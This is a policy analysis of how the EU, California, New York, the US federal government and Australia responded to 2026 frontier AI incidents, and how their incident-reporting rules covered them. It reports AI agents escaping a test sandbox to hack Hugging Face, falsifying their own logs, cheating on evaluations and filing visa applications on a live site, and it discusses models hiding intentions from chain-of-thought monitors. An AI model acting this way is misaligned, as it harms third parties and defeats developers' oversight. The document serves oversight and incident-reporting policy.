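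Weak judicial review probably helped China move quickly, but a regulator can also move quickly where courts can strike down its rules. India changed its internet rules within two months of the Grok images, although the Bombay High Court had struck down an earlier amendment to the same rules in 2024. Review also limits how long a hasty mistake lasts. *The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025) reports that in late 2022 Brazil's electoral court blocked at least two accounts that had shared a politician's posts to criticise her, and took three months to reverse the blocks.

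Nearly all the fast authorities used a power or a draft they already had before the incident, and could take their first step without another body's consent. Many stopped after that step. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked one product, Italy issued an order against one company, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop and report back within five days. None of these actions is known to have produced a general rule that would apply to the next company that releases an image generator.

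## Which frontier AI incidents must be reported

Anyone with an account on X could see the Grok images, so regulators didn't have to wait for xAI to report them. Most frontier AI incidents begin on a developer's computers, and a regulator may never hear of one unless the law makes the company report it. Several such incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. The EU and California already had reporting laws, but neither clearly covered them.

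### The incidents

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers, though nobody had told them to attack another company. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

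The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, but the activity leading up to it had started in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

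The Institute for Law & AI discusses two earlier incidents that became public later. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. By contrast, the Anthropic model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July didn't break into anything.

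### A European definition written for something else

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers any incident or malfunction of an "AI system" that causes one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

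The problem is the term "AI system". In the Act, a model is the trained network, and a system is a particular set-up that uses a model, such as a diagnostic tool for hospitals. Legislators wrote the definition for systems and didn't adapt it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. It fits the Hugging Face breach badly. Nobody died, and Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law. That leaves harm to property, which in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act didn't require OpenAI to report the breach.

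The European Commission, which enforces these duties, interprets them more broadly. Under its guidelines, serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of a secure environment. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if a model can exfiltrate itself, it can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. Under Measure 9.3, a company reports a serious cybersecurity breach if its model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly.

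Neither document binds a court, and it isn't clear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. The Institute points to the number of agents at Hugging Face, the controls they got around and the fact that some of them faked their own transcripts. These facts make a good case for calling this breach serious, but they help less with smaller ones. If ten agents had broken in for an hour, a company could reasonably have decided that the breach was serious or that it wasn't.

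It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, because it applies to models that a company has put on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI said it never meant to release did most of the damage. Agents built on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, a day after the main attack began. Since indirect involvement is enough, Sol probably brought the incident within the Act, and a report would then have to cover the internal model too. Some scholars think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, so the release date may matter less than it seems. But if OpenAI had been testing only the internal model, the argument for a compulsory report would have been much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack.

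OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It didn't report the RubyGems incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Australian one. The Institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It may also have mattered that Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. The AI Office's wider supervisory powers began only on 2 August, according to Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*, so a company that stayed silent in July risked less than it would now.

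The Commission has drafted guidance on a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one agent and one event with a simple cause. An attack by 700 agents that exchanged messages would be hard to describe on a form based on that assumption.

### California's four categories

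California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill sets out four categories:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
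- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

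The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the government would hear about harm on that scale anyway. They then test the Hugging Face breach against each element of the fourth category.

The first element is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that there was deception.

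The second element excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether the models would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion therefore seems better than KQED's, which would cover the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The third element is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe somewhat more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. A breach with limited costs and no injuries is also far less severe than an incident that kills 50 people.

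The third element also requires a company to judge how dangerous an incident was before anyone has investigated it properly. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have passed about three weeks before METR published its evidence of faked logs. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting.

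On 10 August a deputy director at Cal OES told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law wasn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but here the company's own models carried out the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of them triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

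A report would not have told the state much anyway. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a developer need only give the date, briefly describe what happened, explain why the law covers it and state whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries could reveal more than an incident report, but a developer that assesses its risks less thoroughly will have less to include.

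A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but adding a fifth category of reportable incident would take another statute. Cal OES can't add one itself, because the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack only lets it make regulations to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's.

### New York's copy

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a law in Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a broader category of "safety incident," which could include a model acting without a user's request, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, in March 2026, four months before the Hugging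 Face breach exposed the weakness of California's definition.

New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that developers must register from November and that enforcement starts in January 2027.

The more promising difference is that New York gave its new oversight office, DIGIT, the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. DIGIT could, for example, clarify what counts as deception. It is less likely to be able to drop the injury requirement, because legislators wrote that into the Act. But the office must also recommend changes to the Act, so it will have a regular chance to raise the problem. In September 2026, it had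 just hired its first full-time employee.

Matias and Zhang think the Act has a deeper flaw, because it selects models by the computing power and money used to train them. An agent's abilities also depend on its tools, its freedom to act and where people use it. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may never learn that the copy went wrong. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the other companies that supply and run agents.

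### The voluntary federal definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary document that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, contains the clearest American definitions. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. These limits may define the task or keep humans in charge, and they can be explicit or implicit. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt and it takes place entirely inside the company.

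"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent, so obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page isn't a control incident. Some tests would be hard to classify. For example, a researcher once asked an early Mythos model, built by Anthropic, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and then get in touch. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher arguably hadn't instructed it to do.

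The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident an AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both. An unauthorised payment by an AI agent would be only a control incident. The distinction is useful because most existing duties to report cyberattacks fall on the victim, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

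A *near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that found a way out of its test environment but didn't use it would probably count.

These definitions cover far more than the state laws do, but they leave open how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as future work. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is therefore hard to classify. The agencies say a control incident could involve unauthorised communication with outsiders. Anthropic hadn't forbidden its model to submit forms, but it surely didn't want the police to receive false evidence, so the model probably broke an implicit limit. It's unclear, though, whether one tip that went to spam was significant.

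The agencies do ask developers to notify the government, as the ninth of their ten practices.

### Triggers that a company can observe

The Institute for Law & AI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would replace most judgments about risk with events that a company can observe. Whether or not harm followed, a developer would have to report when a model gets around its controls or carries out an autonomous cyberattack, when someone tampers with or steals unreleased weights, or when critical infrastructure is damaged or disrupted. The table applies the existing definitions and these proposed triggers to the four incidents. Most entries are judgments, since no court has ruled on any of them.

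| Incident | EU, on the Commission's reading | California and New York definition | Federal definition (voluntary) | Institute's proposed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Australian health portal, June | Unclear | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Hugging Face, July | Probably | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| False tip to police, July | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |

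Observable triggers would produce more reports, perhaps many more. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", according to Arnold and Llerena, and some of that cheating would count as getting around a control. If California received 10,000 reports a year and each took 15 minutes, the time NHTSA allows for a simple crash report, reading them would take 2,500 hours, less than the work of two full-time analysts. The larger problem is that a serious report could go unnoticed among thousands of trivial ones, so the law would need to set a minimum severity for reporting.

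A company could also avoid having to report observable events by not looking for them. The Institute therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would close the gap NHTSA left when it declined to make car makers search their own data for crashes, though somebody would have to decide which procedures are reasonable.

### Near misses and unreleased models

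GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for both. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, at least five weeks before the main attack. If it had been required to report that activity, the government could have known about it before another company was harmed.

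A warning in May might not have changed anything. OpenAI had the same information, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the company "continued business as usual". A state office with less expertise might not have understood the signs any better, but it could have asked other developers whether they had seen anything similar.

As with cars, the hard part is defining a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm but didn't, which would be very broad for AI agents. The Institute's analysis of EU law would cover only near misses that show a material increase in systemic risk. This narrows the duty, but it requires the kind of judgment that makes California's fourth category so hard to apply. For California, the Institute would also have developers report any other incident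 they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. Developers could comply with that more easily, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had privately thought an incident important.

Unreleased models are easier to bring into the law. SB 53 applies only to incidents involving a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold, and as training becomes more efficient, models below it can match older ones above it. The Institute proposes tying the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model, so that it covers every foundation model the developer builds, including those still in training. For the EU, it suggests covering internal models when a substantial effect there is foreseeable, but it isn't sure the Act allows this.

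The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, because these reports would describe a company's most valuable unreleased work. Reporting can also take staff away from dealing with the incident. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a brief notice at first and a full report once the problem was under control. They would have companies cover less severe events in regular reports instead of urgent ones.

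### Adding categories by regulation

Any list written in 2026 will miss something, so the Institute wants Cal OES to be able to add categories by regulation. Officials could then start work soon after an incident, without waiting for a bill. But companies would be less certain about what they must report in two years, and an ambitious agency could keep adding requirements. Arnold and Llerena favour narrow rulemaking powers, which should limit both problems. Cal OES could also use the power to remove categories, since people eventually learn little from reports of a familiar and well-controlled failure.

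### Investigations and evidence

OpenAI chose to let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the breach, and it set the terms. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded everything in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their report is valuable, but they couldn't establish what managers knew or why they let the tests continue.

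GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which neither SB 53 nor the EU regime requires. The Institute proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems with the help of outside experts, and publish its findings. Giving Cal OES these powers would be quicker than setting up a separate body like the NTSB, but Cal OES also runs the reporting scheme, so it would be investigating incidents that its own scheme may have missed. Either body would need staff who understand frontier AI, and governments would have to compete with developers to hire them.

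Investigators also need records. The Institute would require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must preserve. Anthropic could search its old test runs for break-ins only because it had kept the records. Storing the logs would probably cost developers little compared with the legal exposure, since plaintiffs could demand the same logs.

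Keeping an agent's own transcripts isn't enough either, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Developers would need a separate record that agents can't alter. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. GovAI also wants agents to be easier to trace. After Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, five days passed before the public learned whose agent it was.

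### Incentives to report, and who sees the reports

According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report in the EU doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, but the regulator can still act on what it learns. GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours like those in aviation. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a weaker version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The AI Office could adopt this through guidance, without new legislation, but a company's lawyers may be reluctant to rely on a promise that the office could withdraw.

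Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which once fought California's attempts to regulate frontier AI, now wants a stronger law that goes beyond reporting. Its support makes some of these changes easier to pass, though OpenAI can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller developer.

Cal OES may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers whose models might fail in the same way. A warning could therefore fail to reach those developers, much as one airline's warning about the approach to Dulles reached only its own pilots in 1974. The Institute proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publish anonymised findings. A leaked alert could help an attacker, so it would have to describe the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. GovAI would also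 require the developer that had the incident to produce a plan for fixing the failure, and have someone check that the developer carried it out.

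## How governments responded to the frontier AI incidents of 2026

In the five months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, governments responded with an executive order, a voluntary accord, a guide to good practice, several plans and a list of questions. By early December 2026, none of these had brought a new binding rule for developers into force.

The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The lags are ten days shorter if counted from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. Governments could hardly have responded before then.

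| Date | Response | Days after the breach | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 46 | None; OpenAI agreed to take part |
| 18 September | California's Executive Order N-9-26 | 69 | Binds state agencies, not developers |
| 29 September | White House Accord | 80 | Voluntary |
| 9 October | Super Intelligence Force calls for immediate disclosure | 90 | No known penalty |
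| 16 October | Ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | 97 | Voluntary |
| 10 November | Australia plans a regulator and compulsory reporting | 122 | None until parliament passes a bill, expected in early 2027 |
| 18 November | California publishes recommendations | 130 | Proposals |
| By 24 November | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | At most 136 | Questions under a binding law |
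| 31 December | Deadline for six companies to hire outside auditors | 173 | Voluntary |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards on internal controls | 204 | Voluntary |

### What the governments did

California came closest to acknowledging the gap in its own law. On 10 August, its emergency office told legislators that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. Thirty-nine days later, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to advise by 16 November on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agency also had to consider placing independent verifiers inside developers' labs, having them check the safety documents developers file, and requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models.

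Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a kill switch two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), so the idea was not new. The incidents seem to have changed what he would support more than what anyone knew about the options.

The recommendations went well beyond the causes of the breach. They include wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing during training, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wider reporting and better containment respond directly to what happened in July. The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. That may be worth doing, but the Hugging Face breach provides little evidence either way.

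Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 53 took effect in the January after it passed. On the same timetable, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the breach, although legislators could choose an earlier date.

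The federal government relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House Accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The companies also agreed to protect against models gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That commitment addresses the kind of failure that occurred in July, but the companies have to carry it out themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to them as "police yourselves".

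On 3 December the White House set the two deadlines at the end of the table (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors can spend that month learning how each company works, but they won't yet have a common standard to check it against.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force unveiled in early October, soon faced an incident. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. After Anthropic disclosed this, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm, as Hoefer recounts. On 15 October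 it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Requiring immediate disclosure could have made little difference to the applications filed in May unless Anthropic had noticed them sooner.

The federal practices, published the next day, deal more closely with the causes of the Hugging Face breach. The agencies advise developers to keep logs that agents can't tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. OpenAI had restarted its tests in early July without fully understanding an earlier problem, and some of its agents faked their records. The advice is voluntary, but a developer that followed it would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

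Australia's plan responds to a different incident, the June breach of a government health portal by an OpenAI agent. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government promised to impose six duties on frontier developers, including independent testing of their models and rapid notice of significant incidents, and to create a new regulator that could impose penalties. It has not yet decided what the penalties will be or exactly which companies the law will cover.

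This was unusually quick for Australia, where years of research on platform competition have not produced a bill. A breach of its own portal probably gave the government a stronger reason to act than reports about online advertising did. But ministers also agreed in principle to the platform codes in December 2023, so the announcement is weak evidence that a law will follow on time.

Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission already had enforceable duties to apply to frontier developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security. The first question suggests that the companies' reports hadn't given the Commission a full count. Several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European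 Parliament have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up with its stronger powers, which include fining developers and removing a model from the market.

### Whether OpenAI learned faster than governments

OpenAI's first correction failed. In early July its agents overloaded Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and caused an outage. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. But by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

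In Argyris's terms this was single-loop learning, since the team repaired the service without questioning whether the tests were safe to run. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or grasp its significance. The information didn't reach the people who could act on it, as happened between the council officer, the coroner and the ministers in the sesame case, although here everyone worked for one company.

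OpenAI moved much faster once it understood the problem. It began stopping the tests on 19 July after an alert that day, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. By 18 August it had announced a two-week pause in some training and new rules for handling alerts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

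These monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI already used them on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

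Another escape tested the new measures on 20 September. A research model in training exploited a badly configured DNS resolver, the software that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). OpenAI had evidently become better at detecting escapes, but two months of containment work had not prevented this one.

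Much of that work involved rebuilding OpenAI's research infrastructure after the July breach, including cutting its training clusters off from the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from training to release. OpenAI trains frontier models without any live internet connection and uses its own strongest models to look for ways out. According to 凤凰网, a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order, and the output also stops if the control system itself fails. OpenAI concedes that a more capable model might still get past these barriers.

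Under the August rules, up to an hour could pass between detecting a problem and deciding to pause, so the 35-second stop matters less than it seems. OpenAI has since made that decision automatic when monitoring finds that a model has broken out and reached the live internet. This removes most of the delay if the monitoring detects the breakout.

OpenAI therefore changed its own practice sooner than any government changed the rules for developers. The comparison favours the company, though, because it had the evidence first and didn't have to consult anybody. OpenAI announced its pause 84 days after an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. California issued its executive order 59 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The order did much less than the pause, but California was no slower to take a first step once the problem was public.

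Companies also seem to learn less readily from one another's incidents than from their own. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar break-ins. The search was useful but too narrow to prevent Anthropic's model from filing visa applications on a live government website in August. Anthropic later cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A general rule in August requiring developers to keep test agents off real websites could have prevented the later applications.

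Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

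### Did better-equipped governments respond faster?

The next table compares four governments by the features that might speed up learning. It counts only public steps, and several entries are judgments.

| Feature | California | US federal government | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty that covered the Hugging Face breach | No | No | No | Probably |
| Official investigator | None | None | Temporary review | AI Office |
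| Combined powers | No | No | No | Partly |
| Standing unit | Cal OES | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Office of AI, since July | AI Office |
| Power to amend rules without a statute | Almost none | No binding rules to amend | No binding rules to amend | Partly |
| First public step after the breach | 69 days | 80 days | 122 days | At most 136 days |

The EU had the most features, but its first public step came last. First steps are a poor measure of learning speed, because an announcement is much easier to make than a rule. The EU also needed a new rule less than the others did. OpenAI had reported the breach to the AI Office, which may have begun asking questions long before the public heard about them. None of the four has yet brought a new rule into force in response to the incident, so their total lags can't be compared.

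Legal duties to report incidents did little to prompt these responses. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules, but the law did not require a report on the year's most informative incident. California learned about that incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to make it public. The EU's reporting duty worked better, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident under it.

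*Investigation* is the response most clearly connected to later plans. Australia's review made recommendations that the government accepted in full. In the United States, no federal body was ready to do a similar review because the government had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. METR did part of this work. Two of its staff and a Redwood Research scientist spent six days at OpenAI, and 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

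That was quick, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. But OpenAI had limited which subjects and dates the investigators could examine, and another developer could refuse them any access. METR had already proposed a more regular arrangement, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions and submit the worst for deeper investigation. The Decoder adds that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

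No government fully tested *combined powers*. The Commission comes closest, because it enforces the AI Act, issues guidelines on how to interpret it and can amend parts of it. So far, it has used these powers cautiously in public. It gained its wider supervisory powers only on 2 August, three weeks after the breach, which may explain some of the delay.

*Standing units* probably helped the federal agencies. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and a similar centre at NIST contributed to the ten practices, according to NSA (2026). NIST had also held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The agencies therefore had people and some relevant material before the breach, much as the FCC did before the fake Biden calls. However, neither centre can make its advice binding.

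California responded more slowly because Cal OES lacked the *power to amend rules*. If it had been able to add a category of reportable incident, it could have started drafting in August, when it found that the breach fell outside the law. Instead, the governor had to commission recommendations, and legislators still have to pass a bill. New York's oversight office can make rules, but in September it had almost no staff to write them.

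Politics explains some of the order in which governments acted. Kuang notes that Newsom is a likely presidential candidate, and Newsom contrasted California's action with Trump's record. He therefore had a political reason to act early, whatever powers his agencies had. From these four cases, we can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of such motives.

### What carries over from platforms

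Governments responded more slowly to these incidents than to the Grok images. In the Grok episode, six jurisdictions issued an order or opened a formal investigation within 8 to 32 days. In these incidents, the first public steps came 59 to 126 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and most were weaker.

The main reason is probably a difference in existing powers, which also separated fast and slow regulators of platforms. Indonesia, India and Britain already had powers over X and could use them at once, but most governments had no comparable power over an AI developer's internal tests. A regulator that wants to respond within weeks needs its basic powers before the incident, and this lesson carries over well from platforms to AI.

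Other lessons are harder to apply, because governments can't reach an unreleased model as easily as a social network. Indonesia could block Grok, but blocking a website couldn't have stopped a test on OpenAI's computers. California or the US government could give itself direct power over such tests. Other countries would have to rely mostly on controlling access to their markets. The EU, for example, can threaten to remove a company's models from sale.

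Outsiders also can't easily check whether a correction works. Reuters could test Grok after X restricted it, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the company's containment that way without its permission. A regulator therefore needs either a right to inspect the labs or verifiers inside them, as California is considering.

Secrecy would limit outside scrutiny of the regulator too. California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law, according to CounselStack. The exemption protects trade secrets and could stop attackers from learning about weaknesses. But if Cal OES received a serious warning and did nothing, journalists and researchers might never find out.

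Having few developers makes regulation easier in one way. Six companies could sign the Accord on one afternoon, and a regulator could ask all of them about the same weakness within a day. Platform regulators also have to deal with many small services that may ignore them. But few people outside the AI companies understand frontier AI well, and these people move between government, research and industry. Regulators gain expertise this way and can also lose it to the companies they oversee. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

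The number of capable developers may not stay small either. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Governments that relied on accords and calls to a few companies would miss many of the agents people build on open-source models.

Rules for frontier AI may also go out of date faster than rules for platforms. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service in July, and another model escaped through a DNS resolver in September. A technical rule written in August to close the first route would not have covered the second. A rule requiring developers to keep models off the live internet during training and testing would have covered both, but somebody would still have to test whether stronger models could get around the barriers.

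Monitoring has the same weakness. OpenAI relies on reading its models' chain of thought, but Fortune notes that research, including work by Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought doesn't always reflect why a model acts. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it. The Commission has asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, a statute that required developers to read the chain of thought could soon no longer protect anyone. Legislators would do better to require effective monitoring in the statute and leave the method to a regulation or code that officials can revise. Australia's plan would allow this, since developers would have to update their practices as standards change, but the government has not yet published a bill that says who will update the standards.

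## Does faster learning make governance better?

Leaving technical detail to rules that officials can revise makes sense only if quick revision does some good. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The first rules for a new technology will be partly wrong.
2. Incidents show where they are wrong.
3. Correcting them sooner prevents harm.
4. Rules written quickly are not so much worse that the gain disappears.

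The claim that fast learning helps is almost true by definition, because the definition of learning speed counts only rules that address the cause of an incident. A bad rule made in haste is therefore excluded. But a minister who drafts a rule the week after a disaster can't yet know whether it addresses the cause. Governments can choose only how quickly to act, so the fair test is whether acting quickly tends to produce rules that work.

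### Do incidents show where a rule is wrong?

The first premise looks fairly secure. The EU's draft AI Act did not provide for ChatGPT, and California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened about six months after the definition took effect. A very general rule can last longer. American employers' duty to remove recognised hazards dates from 1970 and still covers dangers nobody had listed. But somebody has to decide what counts as a recognised hazard, and early decisions about a new technology can be wrong too. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser point out in The Regulatory Review that even the baseline for judging AI is unsettled. Chatbots give biased and invented advice, for example, but human advisers often have similar faults.

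The second premise is weaker, because one incident can mislead. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges who make a rule while deciding a case tend to think that case is typical of those the rule will govern, simply because it is in front of them. Ministers are in a similar position after a disaster. A rule modelled on the Hugging Face breach would probably address cyberattacks and miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications, in which a model only filled in forms.

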